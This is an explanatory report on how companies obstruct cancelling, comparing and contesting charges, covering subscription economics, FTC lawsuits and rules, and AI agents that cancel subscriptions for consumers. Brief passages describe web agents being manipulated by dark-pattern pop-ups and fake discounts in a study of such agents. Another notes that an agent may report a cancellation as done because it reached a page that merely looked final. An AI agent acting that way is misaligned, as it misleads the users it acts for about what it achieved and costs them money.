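# AI agents against consumer obstruction: can they cancel, compare and contest for people, and will regulators let them?

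## What is obstruction, and why does it pay?

Obstruction means making a task harder than it needs to be so that people give up. Consumers meet it mostly when their success would cost a company money, such as when they try to cancel a subscription, find a lower price, or get back money the company should not have taken. AI software can now use websites and fill in forms on a person's instructions, and some people have begun to give it these tasks. Companies have responded with contract terms, technical blocks and lawsuits. Regulators and legislators face the question of whether customers may use software to act for them.

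Researchers who study website design class obstruction as one kind of dark pattern, an interface designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification with four other kinds: sneaking (hiding or delaying information), interface interference (making one option more prominent than another), forced action (demanding an extra step before the user can continue) and social engineering (presenting options to exploit people's biases). Most of these work by confusing people, but obstruction can keep a customer from completing a cancellation process they understand perfectly well.

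Behavioural economists use a related term, sludge. *Redesigning Trust* (2026), a paper on financial interfaces, defines it as friction in how choices are laid out that makes it harder for people to get outcomes that would benefit them. The standard example is a cancellation option buried in menus. Sludge overlaps a great deal with obstruction, but it can be accidental, caused by bad software or an understaffed call centre. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (Sheil, Acar and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of obstruction from earlier work that includes the intent to dissuade. Outsiders can rarely prove intent, since a company can nearly always describe an extra screen as a safeguard against mistaken clicks. *Dark patterns and sludge audits* (Mills, Whittle and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by defining dark patterns by their effects, namely harm to users and benefit to vendors.

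### Cancelling, comparing, contesting

In early 2023 Sheil and colleagues posed as customers in several places, including Texas and California, and subscribed to the same American news sites from both states. The Texan and the Californian could each subscribe to the Wall Street Journal online in five clicks. The Californian could cancel online in five clicks too, but the Texan had to phone. California requires companies that sell subscriptions online to let people cancel online, and Texas had no such law. The Journal already offered online cancellation in California, so the phone call cannot have been a technical necessity. Designers call a service that is easy to join but hard to leave a roach motel.

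Obstruction of comparison is less familiar. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how manipulative websites affect AI agents, includes "price comparison prevention" alongside "hard to cancel" in its description of obstruction, and gives the example of a site that hides the price or makes it hard to find. Insurance is an everyday case in which no price is hidden. Research Live's *How ‘sludge’ joined our vocabulary* describes insurers that raise a customer's premium at renewal and charge the higher price unless the customer questions it and phones to ask for a discount.

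Suppose a parking app charges a driver $18 twice for one stay, and the driver contests the second charge. The company accepts complaints only through a form that requires a receipt, a bank statement and a written explanation, and ten days later it asks for the receipt again. The driver could instead ask the card's bank to reverse the payment (a chargeback), but the bank has forms too, and $18 is a poor return for an hour of paperwork.

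The driver's claim is worth pursuing only if p × S is greater than c, where S is the sum at stake, p is the chance of getting it back, and c is the dollar value of the time and annoyance of trying. At even odds, the $18 justifies $9 of effort, and the form has already taken that much. The company can't change S once the charge has gone through, but it largely decides c and has a good deal of influence over p. If the app double-charges 1,000 drivers and 900 of them let it go, the company keeps $16,200 of the $18,000, and no driver has lost enough to make a fuss about. Deceptive Design's *Chapter 19*, from a book on manipulative interfaces, describes the method as a strategy of depletion, which tires users until they abandon the goal or are too worn down to resist a bigger deception.

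Cancelling doesn't quite fit this arithmetic. A reporter for the newspaper trade magazine Editor & Publisher spent about 20 minutes cancelling a subscription that had cost $1 in total, but doing so also prevented future charges. Almost anybody would benefit from spending 20 minutes to stop an unwanted charge of $10 a month, yet people keep paying. Part of the reason is that the charge recurs without the customer having to decide anything. In the model in *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025), a customer who wants to cancel has to make a mental effort, and more effort makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The seller's profit from customers who fail to cancel is called "inattentive revenue". The customers in the model are fully rational and know their own limitations, so the seller earns this money without deceiving anyone.

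### What inertia is worth to a seller

Inertia is economists' term for people's tendency to stay with the default. It is hard to measure because someone who keeps paying for a streaming service may simply like it. To tell the difference, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, looked at what happens when a subscriber's payment card expires or is lost. The seller then usually needs new card details, so a subscription that would have renewed automatically ends unless the subscriber acts.

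The data came from a large US payment card network and ran from August 2017 to December 2021. The study covered ten subscription services in entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers, each with at least 500,000 average monthly subscribers in the data. The services are labelled A to J because the agreement with the data provider forbids naming them. The final sample held 635,021 subscriptions whose card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. About 2% of the original subscribers dropped out in an ordinary month, compared with 8% a month around a card replacement. The rate rose at all ten services, and Service I lost more than 30% of its subscribers at that point.

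Einav and colleagues found in the *American Economic Review* that after people got a new card, the number of grocery and petrol purchases on the account returned almost exactly to its previous level. These purchases involve no subscriptions that could lapse, so the recovery suggests that people don't just move their spending to another card.

Putting a price on inertia requires a model of the subscriber. In a given month, the service is worth v to the subscriber after subtracting its price. This value changes over time according to v(t) = ρ·v(t−1) + ε(t), where ρ governs how long a liking for the service lasts and ε is a random shock. A fully attentive person cancels as soon as v falls below zero. In the inattention model, a subscriber considers whether to cancel in a given month only with probability λ and otherwise renews by default, except that everyone considers it in the month they get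 a new card. The estimates of λ average 0.18, or about one decision every five or six months. The second model assumes that everyone is always attentive but that switching carries a cost κ. Such a person cancels in a normal month only when v drops below −κ, and stays in a card-replacement month only if v is above κ.

Einav and colleagues then simulated ten years of payments with and without inertia. The table gives the services with the smallest and largest gains, the service with the least attentive subscribers, and the mean of all ten services. The months refer to subscribers who would cancel at some point if they were paying attention.

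| Service | Monthly chance of a real decision (λ) | Months subscribed, inattentive | Months subscribed, fully attentive | Extra revenue, inattention model | Extra revenue, switching-cost model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.50 | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% | 17% |
| I | 0.045 | 54.7 | 3.9 | 116% | 213% |
| B | 0.18 | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% | 259% |
| Mean of ten | 0.18 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 87% | 120% |

Service B gains the most from inertia, although its subscribers are no more inattentive than average. The estimates suggest that nearly everyone who joins B barely wants it at the outset, so attentive customers would soon cancel. Inertia also costs some people more than others. The economists treat cash advances, an expensive way to borrow, as a sign of low financial sophistication. Among the 1.4% of consumers who had ever used their card for one, the ratio of revenue with inertia to revenue without it was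 75% larger on average.

These large numbers measure inertia from every cause, and obstruction is only one of them. The card data cannot separate people who forgot from people who found cancelling too much trouble, and κ combines the effort of cancelling with the effort of renewing. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the stronger cause, though they call the evidence circumstantial. If they are right, a company with one-click cancellation could still collect much of that 87%. In *Discussion*, a set of slides responding to the paper, Strulov-Shlain concluded that much of sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers, and added that how bad this is depends on why they don't cancel.

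The simulations also hold prices and the pool of new subscribers fixed, but there is good evidence that the pool changes with the contract offered. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, offered over a million readers of a European newspaper either a contract that renewed automatically or one that cancelled automatically. Many readers were inert, but most anticipated this. Automatic renewal made money for the newspaper in the short term, but it cut the number of people who subscribed by 35% and the total number of subscribers by 23% over 20 months.

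It is less clear how far this applies to obstruction. A wary customer can refuse auto-renewal because it is part of the offer, but discovers a telephone queue only when trying to cancel. Of the nine American sites in the study by Sheil and colleagues, eight disclosed automatic renewal during sign-up, but only six gave any information about cancelling at that stage. People can't easily avoid a difficulty they haven't seen, so a company has some reason to make cancelling hard rather than offer unattractive terms.

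### How common it is

Sheil and colleagues also supply the most careful count of cancellation hurdles. Between 5 January and 7 February 2023 they took out 67 subscriptions to 34 news sites in the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, then cancelled them all, recording the screen. They could cancel 63 of them online. American customers needed an average of 3.5 clicks to subscribe and 5.8 to cancel; Europeans on European sites needed 3.5 and 4.9. Seven of the nine American sites presented a discount or other special offer during cancellation, and Bloomberg made customers cancel through a chatbot, which took ten clicks. Two extra clicks are a small obstacle, though Sheil and colleagues warn that clicks may be a poor measure of the difficulty people experience.

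So outright barriers were rare on news sites, but minor ones were common. Charles Jun, who had to cancel 22 digital newspaper subscriptions for an American journalism institute, had a similar experience. Many were easy to cancel and a handful were "infuriating", according to Editor & Publisher. The Swedish Consumers' Association found worse when it reviewed 20 entertainment and news services in autumn 2024. Its report, *Are you sure you want to leave us* (2024), describes deceptive design in every service's cancellation process. But the association counted anything from an unnecessary step to a missing cancel function as deceptive, and it was campaigning for stricter rules.

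Broader surveys provide less evidence about cancellation in particular. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, joined authorities from other countries in a review of 642 subscription websites and apps between 29 January and 2 February 2024. Ersoy and colleagues report that nearly 76% had at least one possible dark pattern, but that figure covers dark patterns of all kinds. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 4 Digital Subscriptions* reports that 69% of the consumers consulted in the European Commission's review of its consumer law had met some technical difficulty in cancelling an online contract. The law firm Freshfields advises treating the Commission's survey statistics with caution, because they rest on opinion and because some people may find a process difficult through lack of experience online. That is a fair objection to the 69%, but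 it doesn't apply to the Texan's phone call.

### Software that acts for the customer

A consumer agent is AI software that acts for a consumer, on that consumer's instructions, in dealings with companies. Because the software must be able to act, Ersoy and colleagues exclude chatbots that can fetch a shop's pages but cannot put anything in the basket. The consumer agents they study are browser agents, which use a website as a person would, by reading the page, clicking and typing. They therefore need no special connection to the company's systems and, in principle, no cooperation from the company.

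A company agent, by contrast, is AI software that a company uses to deal with its customers, for example to answer complaints or talk them out of leaving. (Bloomberg's cancellation chatbot did this job, whether or not it used AI.) A bulk scraper copies thousands of pages, perhaps for a rival's price list or a training dataset, and is not acting for a customer with an account to settle. A consumer agent acts for one person, but both it and the scraper are automated visitors to the company's servers, so a block aimed at one can easily stop the other.

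The case for consumer agents starts from the parking driver's calculation. If software fills in the form, waits ten days and sends the receipt again, c shrinks to a minute of instruction and a little computing. The $18 is then worth claiming even at poor odds, so friction no longer deters drivers and the parking company hears from all 1,000 of them. Likewise, the insurer gets a query from every customer at every renewal.

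For subscriptions, the agent would also have to watch the account unprompted, since a person who has forgotten a payment won't ask anyone to stop it. It might not have to do much more than that. In the inattention model, making subscribers choose again every six months removed 45% of the excess revenue, and an agent could do the same job for its user by asking twice a year whether to keep each subscription.

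Whether c falls that far has to be tested. A company may insist on hearing the account holder's voice or send a code to their phone, so the person has to take part again. An agent that cancels the wrong service creates a new chore. The company also still designs the process, so it can replace a tedious form with a check that people pass in seconds and software fails.

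## What have regulators done about obstruction itself?

Since 2010, American federal law has set some limits on how companies design their cancellation processes. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) applies to online sales with a "negative option", an offer in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. Examples include automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. Sellers may charge for these only if they clearly disclose the material terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges.

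Congress did not define "simple" or require the FTC to define it by regulation, so the agency has argued over the word one company at a time. ROSCA does give the agency strong remedies. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a notice asking for public comment, explains that a violation of ROSCA counts as a violation of an FTC rule, which lets the agency seek civil penalties as well as refunds. The power to seek refunds became more important in 2021, when the Supreme Court rejected lower courts' view that another part of the FTC's governing statute allowed them.

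ROSCA applies only to online sales. A separate rule covers telephone sales, and the FTC's original Negative Option Rule, from 1973, covers only plans like book-of-the-month clubs. FTC staff estimated in 2024 that only 25 sellers were subject to it. For a contract signed at a gym's front desk, the agency has to rely on its general power against unfair or deceptive practices and prove each case on its own facts. In August 2025 the FTC sued the company behind LA Fitness, alleging that it made members cancel in person or by post, and a browser agent can't cancel in person for someone.

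### Amazon, Uber and the pace of lawsuits

The largest case concerned Prime, Amazon's paid membership. The FTC's complaint of June 2023 described a cancellation process of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, which Amazon's staff called "Iliad", after Homer's epic. The agency also alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent, partly through confusing checkout screens. Customers who wanted to decline Prime had to press a button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping". According to the FTC, executives and employees discussed the problem in internal documents, where one comment called "subscription driving" "a bit of a shady world".

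On 17 September 2025 a federal judge ruled for the FTC on some of the ROSCA claims. Opening arguments began the following Tuesday, and Amazon settled two days later, as Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reported. Amazon and the two executives the FTC had also sued admitted no guilt. The company agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, and to let them cancel easily, without cost or delay, by the same method they used to sign up.

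Amazon's refunds were capped at $51 each, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon, FTC Reach $2.5 Billion Deal in Prime Subscription Case* (2025). That covers a little over three months of Prime at $14.99 a month. Someone who paid for an unwanted year at that price would recover less than a third of the money. The FTC described the $1.5 billion in refunds as full relief for an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each. That could be right on average, since many people may have noticed the charge within a few months, but it can't be right for those who paid for much longer.

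The money also came late, more than four years after EPIC, an American privacy group, and other consumer organisations had highlighted Prime's design, according to EPIC's press release *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). Amazon told the Epoch Times that the settlement's terms largely matched the process it had already used for several years, according to California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* (2025). If so, the order mainly stops Amazon from going back to its old design. Amazon simplified cancellation in April 2023, two months before the FTC sued, and the FTC's complaint attributed the change to the agency's pressure. An investigation can therefore lead a company to fix a design before any judgment, at least when the company knows that a suit is coming.

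It is harder to tell whether $2.5 billion deters anyone. Amazon took in more than $12 billion from subscriptions in the second quarter of 2025, so the settlement equaled less than three weeks of that revenue. The comparison is rough, because the figure covers all of Amazon's subscriptions and nobody outside the company knows how much of it came from people who had tried to leave. This was also only the third ROSCA case in which the FTC had obtained a civil penalty, fifteen years after the law passed, so a company weighing the risk in 2024 had little reason to expect one.

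Uber is fighting a lawsuit that the FTC (2025) filed in April of that year over Uber One, a subscription that promises savings on rides and deliveries. The agency alleges that cancelling could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions. It says Uber could ask customers why they wanted to cancel, urge them to pause instead and then make them offers to stay. Some customers allegedly had to contact customer support but were given no way to do so.

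Cancelling was allegedly harder just before a payment. The FTC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that it ordinarily took at least 12 actions and 7 screens, with no mention of cancellation until the fourth screen. In the 48 hours before the next payment, it alleges, Uber removed the cancel option from its apps, which produced the longer route. People often remember a subscription when a payment is coming up, so a barrier then would catch many of those trying to leave. Uber replied that its sign-up and cancellation process is clear, simple and lawful, according to FOX LA's *FTC Uber lawsuit*.

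In December 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia joined the FTC's suit against Uber, and the FTC added a request for civil penalties. Law360's *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight* reported that in June 2026 a magistrate judge refused to give Uber more time to hand over data and described the company as being in "nonstop violation" of an April deadline. *Uber One Class Action and FTC Lawsuit Over Sign-Ups* (Levine, 2026) puts the trial in 2027. A subscriber whom Uber overcharged in early 2025 will therefore wait about two years for a verdict, and an appeal could add to that.

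Smaller cases don't always move faster. The FTC sued Match Group, which owns dating sites, in 2019 and settled in August 2025. Cleo AI, whose app offers cash advances and a chatbot for managing money, settled in March 2025 over allegations that included preventing customers who still owed an advance from cancelling their subscription. Refunds did not follow until October 2026. In January 2026 the agency opened a case against JustAnswer, a website that sells answers from professionals, alleging misconduct over recurring charges.

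### The rule that nearly took effect

The FTC tried to replace this case-by-case work with a general standard. Its "click-to-cancel" rule, adopted in October 2024 by three votes to two, covered every negative option, whether a customer had signed up online, by phone or in person. It banned misrepresentations and required clear disclosure, separate consent to the recurring charge, and cancellation "at least as easy" as signing up. Under that standard, the FTC could compare the number of screens needed to cancel with the number needed to sign up, instead of having to persuade a judge that 23 screens are too many.

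Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and trade associations for cable companies, advertisers and security firms, challenged the rule in four federal appeals courts. A random draw sent the cases to the Eighth Circuit, which struck down the whole rule on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply with it in full.

The reason was that the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis comparing the costs and benefits of its proposal with those of reasonable alternatives. The law requires the agency to publish this analysis, on which the public can comment, when a proposed rule amendment would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. The FTC skipped it because it estimated in 2023 that the rule would fall below that threshold. According to the Eighth Circuit's *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, the agency's own hearing officer, an administrative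 law judge, then found that it would not.

The FTC believed that 106,000 businesses offered negative options, so the judge calculated that compliance would cost $100 million in total if each business spent $943. At the lowest hourly rates in evidence for lawyers, web developers and other professionals, $943 would pay for about 23 hours of work, and the judge thought it unrealistic that every business would need less. The FTC had argued that most sellers already had some form of disclosure, consent and cancellation in place and would have little to change. But the judge pointed out that if nearly all of them already complied, the abuses that justified the rule could hardly be widespread.

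The FTC could have published the analysis at that point and reopened the comments, but it issued a final rule with a final analysis instead. It told the court that the omission did no harm because even its lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. The judges replied that the business groups had lost the chance to argue for narrower alternatives before the FTC made up its mind, and that their arguments might have mattered because the vote was three to two. They also worried that an agency could avoid scrutiny by starting with an unrealistically low estimate.

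The decision does not settle whether difficult cancellation is unfair, and the judges wrote that they did not endorse deceptive subscription practices. It also leaves open the broader objections to the rule. The FTC may write rules only against practices that it defines "with specificity" and has reason to believe are "prevalent". The challengers called the rule a "one-size-fits-all regulation" of subscriptions and argued that evidence from some industries could not justify regulating all industries. The FTC cited dozens of enforcement cases, consumer complaints and economic studies. Any new rule of similar breadth would probably face the same dispute.

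In March 2026 the FTC started again by publishing an advance notice, the first formal step towards a new rule, and took comments until 13 April. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the 2024 rule and argued in May 2025 for suing bad actors rather than spending years on rules, as Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) recounts. The FTC could now propose a rule, propose specific amendments or do nothing, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). It appears not to have proposed a rule so far. In *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen says it expects the process to take years. The last attempt took five years from advance notice to final vote, so the same timetable would produce a new rule in 2031.

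In the notice, the FTC asks how long people take to cancel, how often they try and fail, and how much they spend after trying. The answers would help to distinguish obstruction from forgetfulness, which Einav and colleagues could not do with their card data. The agency also asks whether it is unfair to offer customers a discount when they try to leave. Such offers were common on the American news sites that Sheil and colleagues tested. They lengthen the process but sometimes leave the customer with a better price.

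### Cities, states and other countries

The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission's Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025) that state laws survived the court's decision, and it singles out those of California and New York as comprehensive. Since July 2025, California has allowed companies to show a retention offer during online cancellation only if they display a "click to cancel" button alongside it. Colorado, Vermont and Virginia have their own statutes, with varying levels of protection.

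The newest American rule is New York City's. Since 1 October 2026, the city has required companies to make a subscription as easy to cancel as it was to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). This is close to the standard that the Eighth Circuit struck down. *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US* (Williams, 2026) describes widespread support for such measures.

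Bode, in *Click to cancel*, welcomes the city's rule but doubts that it will be enforced. Bode argues that states have passed right-to-repair laws and then failed to act when manufacturers ignored them, because suing a rich company is slow and expensive. Bode is a campaigner, and the city's rule is too new to have an enforcement record. But the concern fits the federal experience, where even the FTC took 27 months to get from a complaint to a settlement with Amazon.

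Local rules also let companies make cancellation easier in some places than in others. A company that builds a simple cancellation page for New Yorkers does not have to offer it to customers elsewhere. In 2023, The Wall Street Journal let Californians cancel online but made Texans call. A consumer agent may therefore have to cancel the same subscription in quite different ways, depending on where its user lives.

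The European Union has gone further in prescribing the button itself. Under a 2023 directive, companies that sell to consumers online have had to provide an electronic withdrawal function since 19 June 2026. It must be easy to find throughout the withdrawal period and labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. After the customer identifies the contract and confirms the decision, the company must send an acknowledgement. A standard label also helps AI agents, which can look for much the same words on every site.

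But the right to withdraw is narrower than a right to cancel. It normally lets a customer back out within 14 days of an online purchase, so it doesn't help someone who wants to end a subscription in its second year. National laws fill some of this gap. Since July 2022, Germany has required a cancellation button for ongoing contracts made online.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 will require companies to let people end a subscription in a straightforward way, without steps that are not reasonably necessary, and to let anyone who signed up online cancel online. Companies will also have to send reminders, typically every six months for a subscription that renews monthly. The government planned to start these rules in spring 2026, but in 2025 it delayed them until autumn 2026 at the earliest. The Act's enforcement powers are already in force. Since April 2025 the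 regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has not needed to go to court before fining companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law.

The reminders address inattention, which an easy exit does not. If Einav and colleagues are right that inattention matters more than the trouble of cancelling, a perfect cancel button will not help the many subscribers who never look for it. The British rules should reduce sellers' gains from inertia by less than the forced six-monthly choice that Einav and colleagues simulated, because a customer who ignores the reminder email keeps paying. A consumer agent that read the email and asked its user what to do could make up some of the difference.

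### Rules or lawsuits

Complaints to the FTC about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025, or over 32,000 a year. The increase may partly reflect more subscriptions or more willingness to complain, so it is weak evidence that companies are behaving worse. Still, with this many complaints, lawsuits can address little of the problem. Between January 2025 and March 2026 the agency opened five cases and approved six settlements, while it estimates that 106,000 US businesses use negative options. Most of those businesses may treat their customers decently, but one that doesn't can reasonably expect the FTC not to act against it.

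A rule changes the incentive for all companies at once, and it protects people who will never complain, join a class action or use an agent. A company also spends less building an easy cancellation process once than thousands of customers lose working through a hard one. The FTC estimated that the benefits would be seven times the costs, which supports this argument, but the court objected that businesses never got a proper chance to challenge the agency's figures. The cable companies' trade association estimated that compliance would cost each major operator between $12 million and $25 million.

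Melissa Holyoak, the other commissioner who voted against the 2024 rule, raised a different worry, that companies would drop renewal terms that honest businesses and their customers find valuable. This could happen where penalties are large and the standard is vague, and "as easy as signing up" is vaguer than it looks. For example, a one-click sign-up may rely on a stored card, while a cancellation might need an identity check. However, automatic renewal itself put off many of the newspaper readers whom Miller and colleagues studied. If wary customers also stay away because they fear that cancelling will be difficult, a legal guarantee of easy cancellation might win some of them back.

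The clear advantage of lawsuits in the United States so far is that some have finished. The Amazon case produced $1.5 billion in refunds, while the general rule produced nothing. Lawsuits also let the FTC obtain internal documents and hold named executives to account. Ferguson's preference for them is easier to defend after the Eighth Circuit's decision. But a customer facing an obstructive process today gains little from a settlement several years away. This is where a consumer agent could help most, because it can start working without a court or the FTC's attention.

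Cancellation rules would also leave other kinds of obstruction in place, even if every government adopted and enforced them. They would not make an insurer tell a loyal customer that a lower price was available on request, or help the driver whom the parking app charged twice, because a parking fee is not a subscription. The FTC could still sue the parking company under its general power against unfair practices, but an agency that opened five subscription cases in fourteen months is unlikely to pursue a firm that has kept $16,200 of 900 drivers' money.

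## How does an agent cancel or compare, and does it succeed when sites resist?

To cancel a subscription for someone, an agent has to find the charge, get permission, show the company that it acts for the account holder, complete the cancellation process and bring back evidence that the payments will stop. If it fails at any step, the customer keeps paying, and the first two steps can fail before the company resists at all.

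### One cancellation from start to finish

Suppose someone starts a free month of a streaming service, watches nothing, and will soon pay $12 a month. Rocket Money, an American budgeting app that also cancels subscriptions, can see its members' payments because they link their bank and card accounts to it. According to Moneywise, the app makes the link through Plaid, which connects financial apps to banks, and never stores the bank login. Software can easily recognise a monthly payment of the same amount to the same company. A subscription bought through an app store is harder to identify because the statement may show the store's name instead of the service's.

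A bank feed shows a free trial only after the first payment has gone through. The customer usually has a welcome email with the end date, so an agent that reads email can act in time. Rowan, the AI assistant that Rocket Money introduced in September 2026, looks for new trials this way if the member connects an email account. *What is Rowan by Rocket Money* (Devereux, 2026), written by the company's director of copy, gives the example of an unused streaming trial. Three weeks in, Rowan texts the member to ask whether they like the service or want to cancel, and the member replies "cancel".

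That text may matter more than anything the agent does afterwards. Inattentive subscribers rarely reconsider a payment, and a question just before they are charged makes them do so. The agent also needs the answer, because a bank statement can't show whether someone else in the house watches the service.

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, handles many kinds of task and has a more general permission system. A separate program called Sentinel checks each action before it reaches the internet, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can limit access to reading only, or to a single task, service, transaction or period. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of actions that need approval. Cancelling a service can be just as hard to undo, for instance when a customer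 gives up an old price that the seller no longer offers.

According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives acknowledged that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. The company therefore lets Muse proceed with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

The agent then has to log in. A member who wants Rocket Money to cancel Amazon Prime has to supply the email address and password of the account that Amazon is billing, according to Rocket Money's *Why do I need to provide more information to cancel my subscription?*. If the details don't match, the request stops and the member gets an email saying the cancellation is blocked. This must be a common problem with the subscriptions people most want to cancel, since someone who has forgotten a service has probably forgotten its password too. Meta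 says Muse can use stored passwords without exposing them to the AI model. Neither arrangement helps much if the company sends a one-time code to the customer's phone and the customer isn't available to pass it on.

Once inside the account, a browser agent works in a loop. The AI model receives the user's instruction and a picture or text version of the current page, then chooses one action, such as clicking a link. Software carries out the action and returns the new page. Some agents number every button and link so the model can choose one by its number, a method called set-of-marks. In others, the model gives the screen coordinates of the click.

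On a cancellation page, the model has to recognise that "pause instead" and "keep my benefits" do not cancel the subscription. The right choice also depends on what the user wants. Someone leaving because of the price might accept three months at half price, but for someone who never watches anything, the offer would only delay cancelling. An agent can stop and ask the user, or the user can give it a standing instruction at the start.

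Agents are also more likely to fail when cancellation takes more steps. The FTC alleges that cancelling Uber One ordinarily took at least 12 actions and could take 32. If an agent handles each action correctly 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes the 12-action version 89% of the time and the 32-action version 72% of the time. At 95% per action, the figures fall to 54% and 19%. These estimates are pessimistic because real agents can often go back and try again, but they show how a company could make agents fail just by adding steps, without using any tricks.

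The last step is to get proof that the cancellation worked. Rocket Money emails members when a cancellation goes through and asks anyone who is still charged to reply so that staff can take it up with the company billing them, according to Rocket Money's *Subscription cancellation FAQs*. Muse keeps a log of what it has done and plans to do. A log is useful, but the best evidence comes from outside the agent: the company's own confirmation and a bank statement without the charge. A service connected to the customer's bank can check the statement itself, but a browser agent without that access may report success because it reached a page that looked final.

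### Websites, phone lines and staff

A browser agent can cancel a subscription in minutes if the company allows online cancellation and doesn't block automated visitors. It would not have helped a Texan who had to phone the Wall Street Journal to cancel in 2023.

Agents that make phone calls could fill this gap. Pine AI, which appeared in early 2025, describes its product as an agent that phones and emails companies for the user, including to appeal denied insurance claims. Muse can make calls too, phoning businesses to book a haircut, check stock or get a quote, and then giving the user a transcript, according to *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). Businesses are happy to take calls like these, but someone phoning to cancel will often face identity questions and an employee whose job is to change the caller's mind. Success at booking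 haircuts would therefore be weak evidence that Muse can cancel.

Meta has been testing human callers even for simple calls. In September 2026 it switched on a "human concierge" for half of its employees, who could opt out, and contractors took over some of the calls that staff had asked Muse to make. Some employees warned that private information could accidentally reach the contractors. Meta said it would release the feature only with proper disclosures. Facebook ran a similar service, M, from 2015 to 2018, and according to Stanciuc, M never automated more than about 30% of the work. Speech software is far better now, but Meta evidently still saw some use in human callers.

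Rocket Money has relied on people for much longer. Its cancellations run through "structured workflows with human verification", according to its listing in Apple's app store. A member picks a subscription in the app and either asks for instructions to cancel it alone or taps "Cancel This For Me", in which case the service contacts the merchant's support team, verifies the account and waits for confirmation. Rocket Money says this typically takes 2 to 10 business days, though some cancellations finish the same day and others take longer.

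Ten business days is two weeks, so a member who asks a week before renewal may pay for another month. The company could shorten the wait with an agent that works through the website, but staff can do things that software can't, such as solving a puzzle meant to detect bots or explaining an odd case to a support worker. Subscriptions have to pay for that staff time, though, which brings back some of the expense that automation removes.

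Banks offer a more limited version of the same service. U.S. Bank lets customers cancel a subscription from the transaction in its app if they paid with its credit card and their details match the merchant's records. The cancellation may take a few days, and the customer may still owe another charge or a fee for leaving a fixed-term contract early.

### Comparing prices

Comparing is easier than cancelling in some ways. An agent can usually read a shop's prices without an account or a password, and a mistake doesn't cost the user anything yet. If one shop hides its prices, the agent can try another, whereas only the streaming service can end a streaming subscription. A shop that is hard for agents to read may therefore lose sales, so it has a reason to be clear, unlike a company that is losing a subscriber.

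A bad comparison is much harder to notice than a failed cancellation, which shows up as another charge. A customer who paid $60 for something on sale elsewhere for $50 will probably never find out. An agent also has to compare like with like, which can mean putting an item in the basket to see the delivery fee, or unticking an extra that the shop has already selected. To compare insurance, it has to give each company the same answers to a long form before getting a quote, so it needs a lot of personal information even though it never logs in.

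Agents can also go wrong when people ask for "the best" without saying what that means. In one test from *DECEPTICON*, researchers told an agent to buy the best air fryer on a website and added a pop-up warning that Air Fryer B would soon be gone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash closed the pop-up but, when allowed to reason at length, later treated it as a possible sign of quality and chose Air Fryer B. In another case, an agent preferred a fryer supposedly reduced from $1,669.99 to $882.90 over one that simply cost $882.90. A person might make the same mistake, but when an agent makes it, the main advantage of comparing by machine is lost.

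### What Rowan and Muse cost, and what they achieve

Rowan comes with Rocket Money's Premium+ plan, which costs $15 a month. The cheaper Premium plan also includes help with cancelling, and members choose to pay between $72 and $144 a year, Moneywise reports. If Rocket Money negotiates a bill for Premium members, they also pay 35% to 60% of the first year's savings, at a rate they choose. For an internet bill cut by $15 a month, the fee is $63 to $108. Premium+ members pay no negotiation fee.

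Whether Rowan pays for itself depends on how many subscriptions a household has forgotten. In simulations by Einav and colleagues, inattentive people who would eventually have cancelled stayed subscribed about 21 months longer than attentive ones, averaged across ten services. At $10 a month, they lose about $210. Rowan would cost about $315 over the same 21 months, so it needs to cancel two such subscriptions, or cancel one and get a decent bill reduction. A careful user could join for a month, cancel everything unwanted and leave, but people who reliably do that tend not to have forgotten subscriptions.

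Members connect their bank accounts to Rowan and may also connect their Gmail. They need an American mobile number and a carrier that supports RCS, a newer kind of text message, and Rocket Money's *What is Rowan?* lists several networks that don't work. The same help page says Rowan "may be able to start eligible cancellation or negotiation requests", which is more cautious than the advertising. Rocket Money's *Put your money at ease, with Rowan* says the service will wait for approval before doing anything that touches a member's money, and that it runs on models from the AI developer Anthropic.

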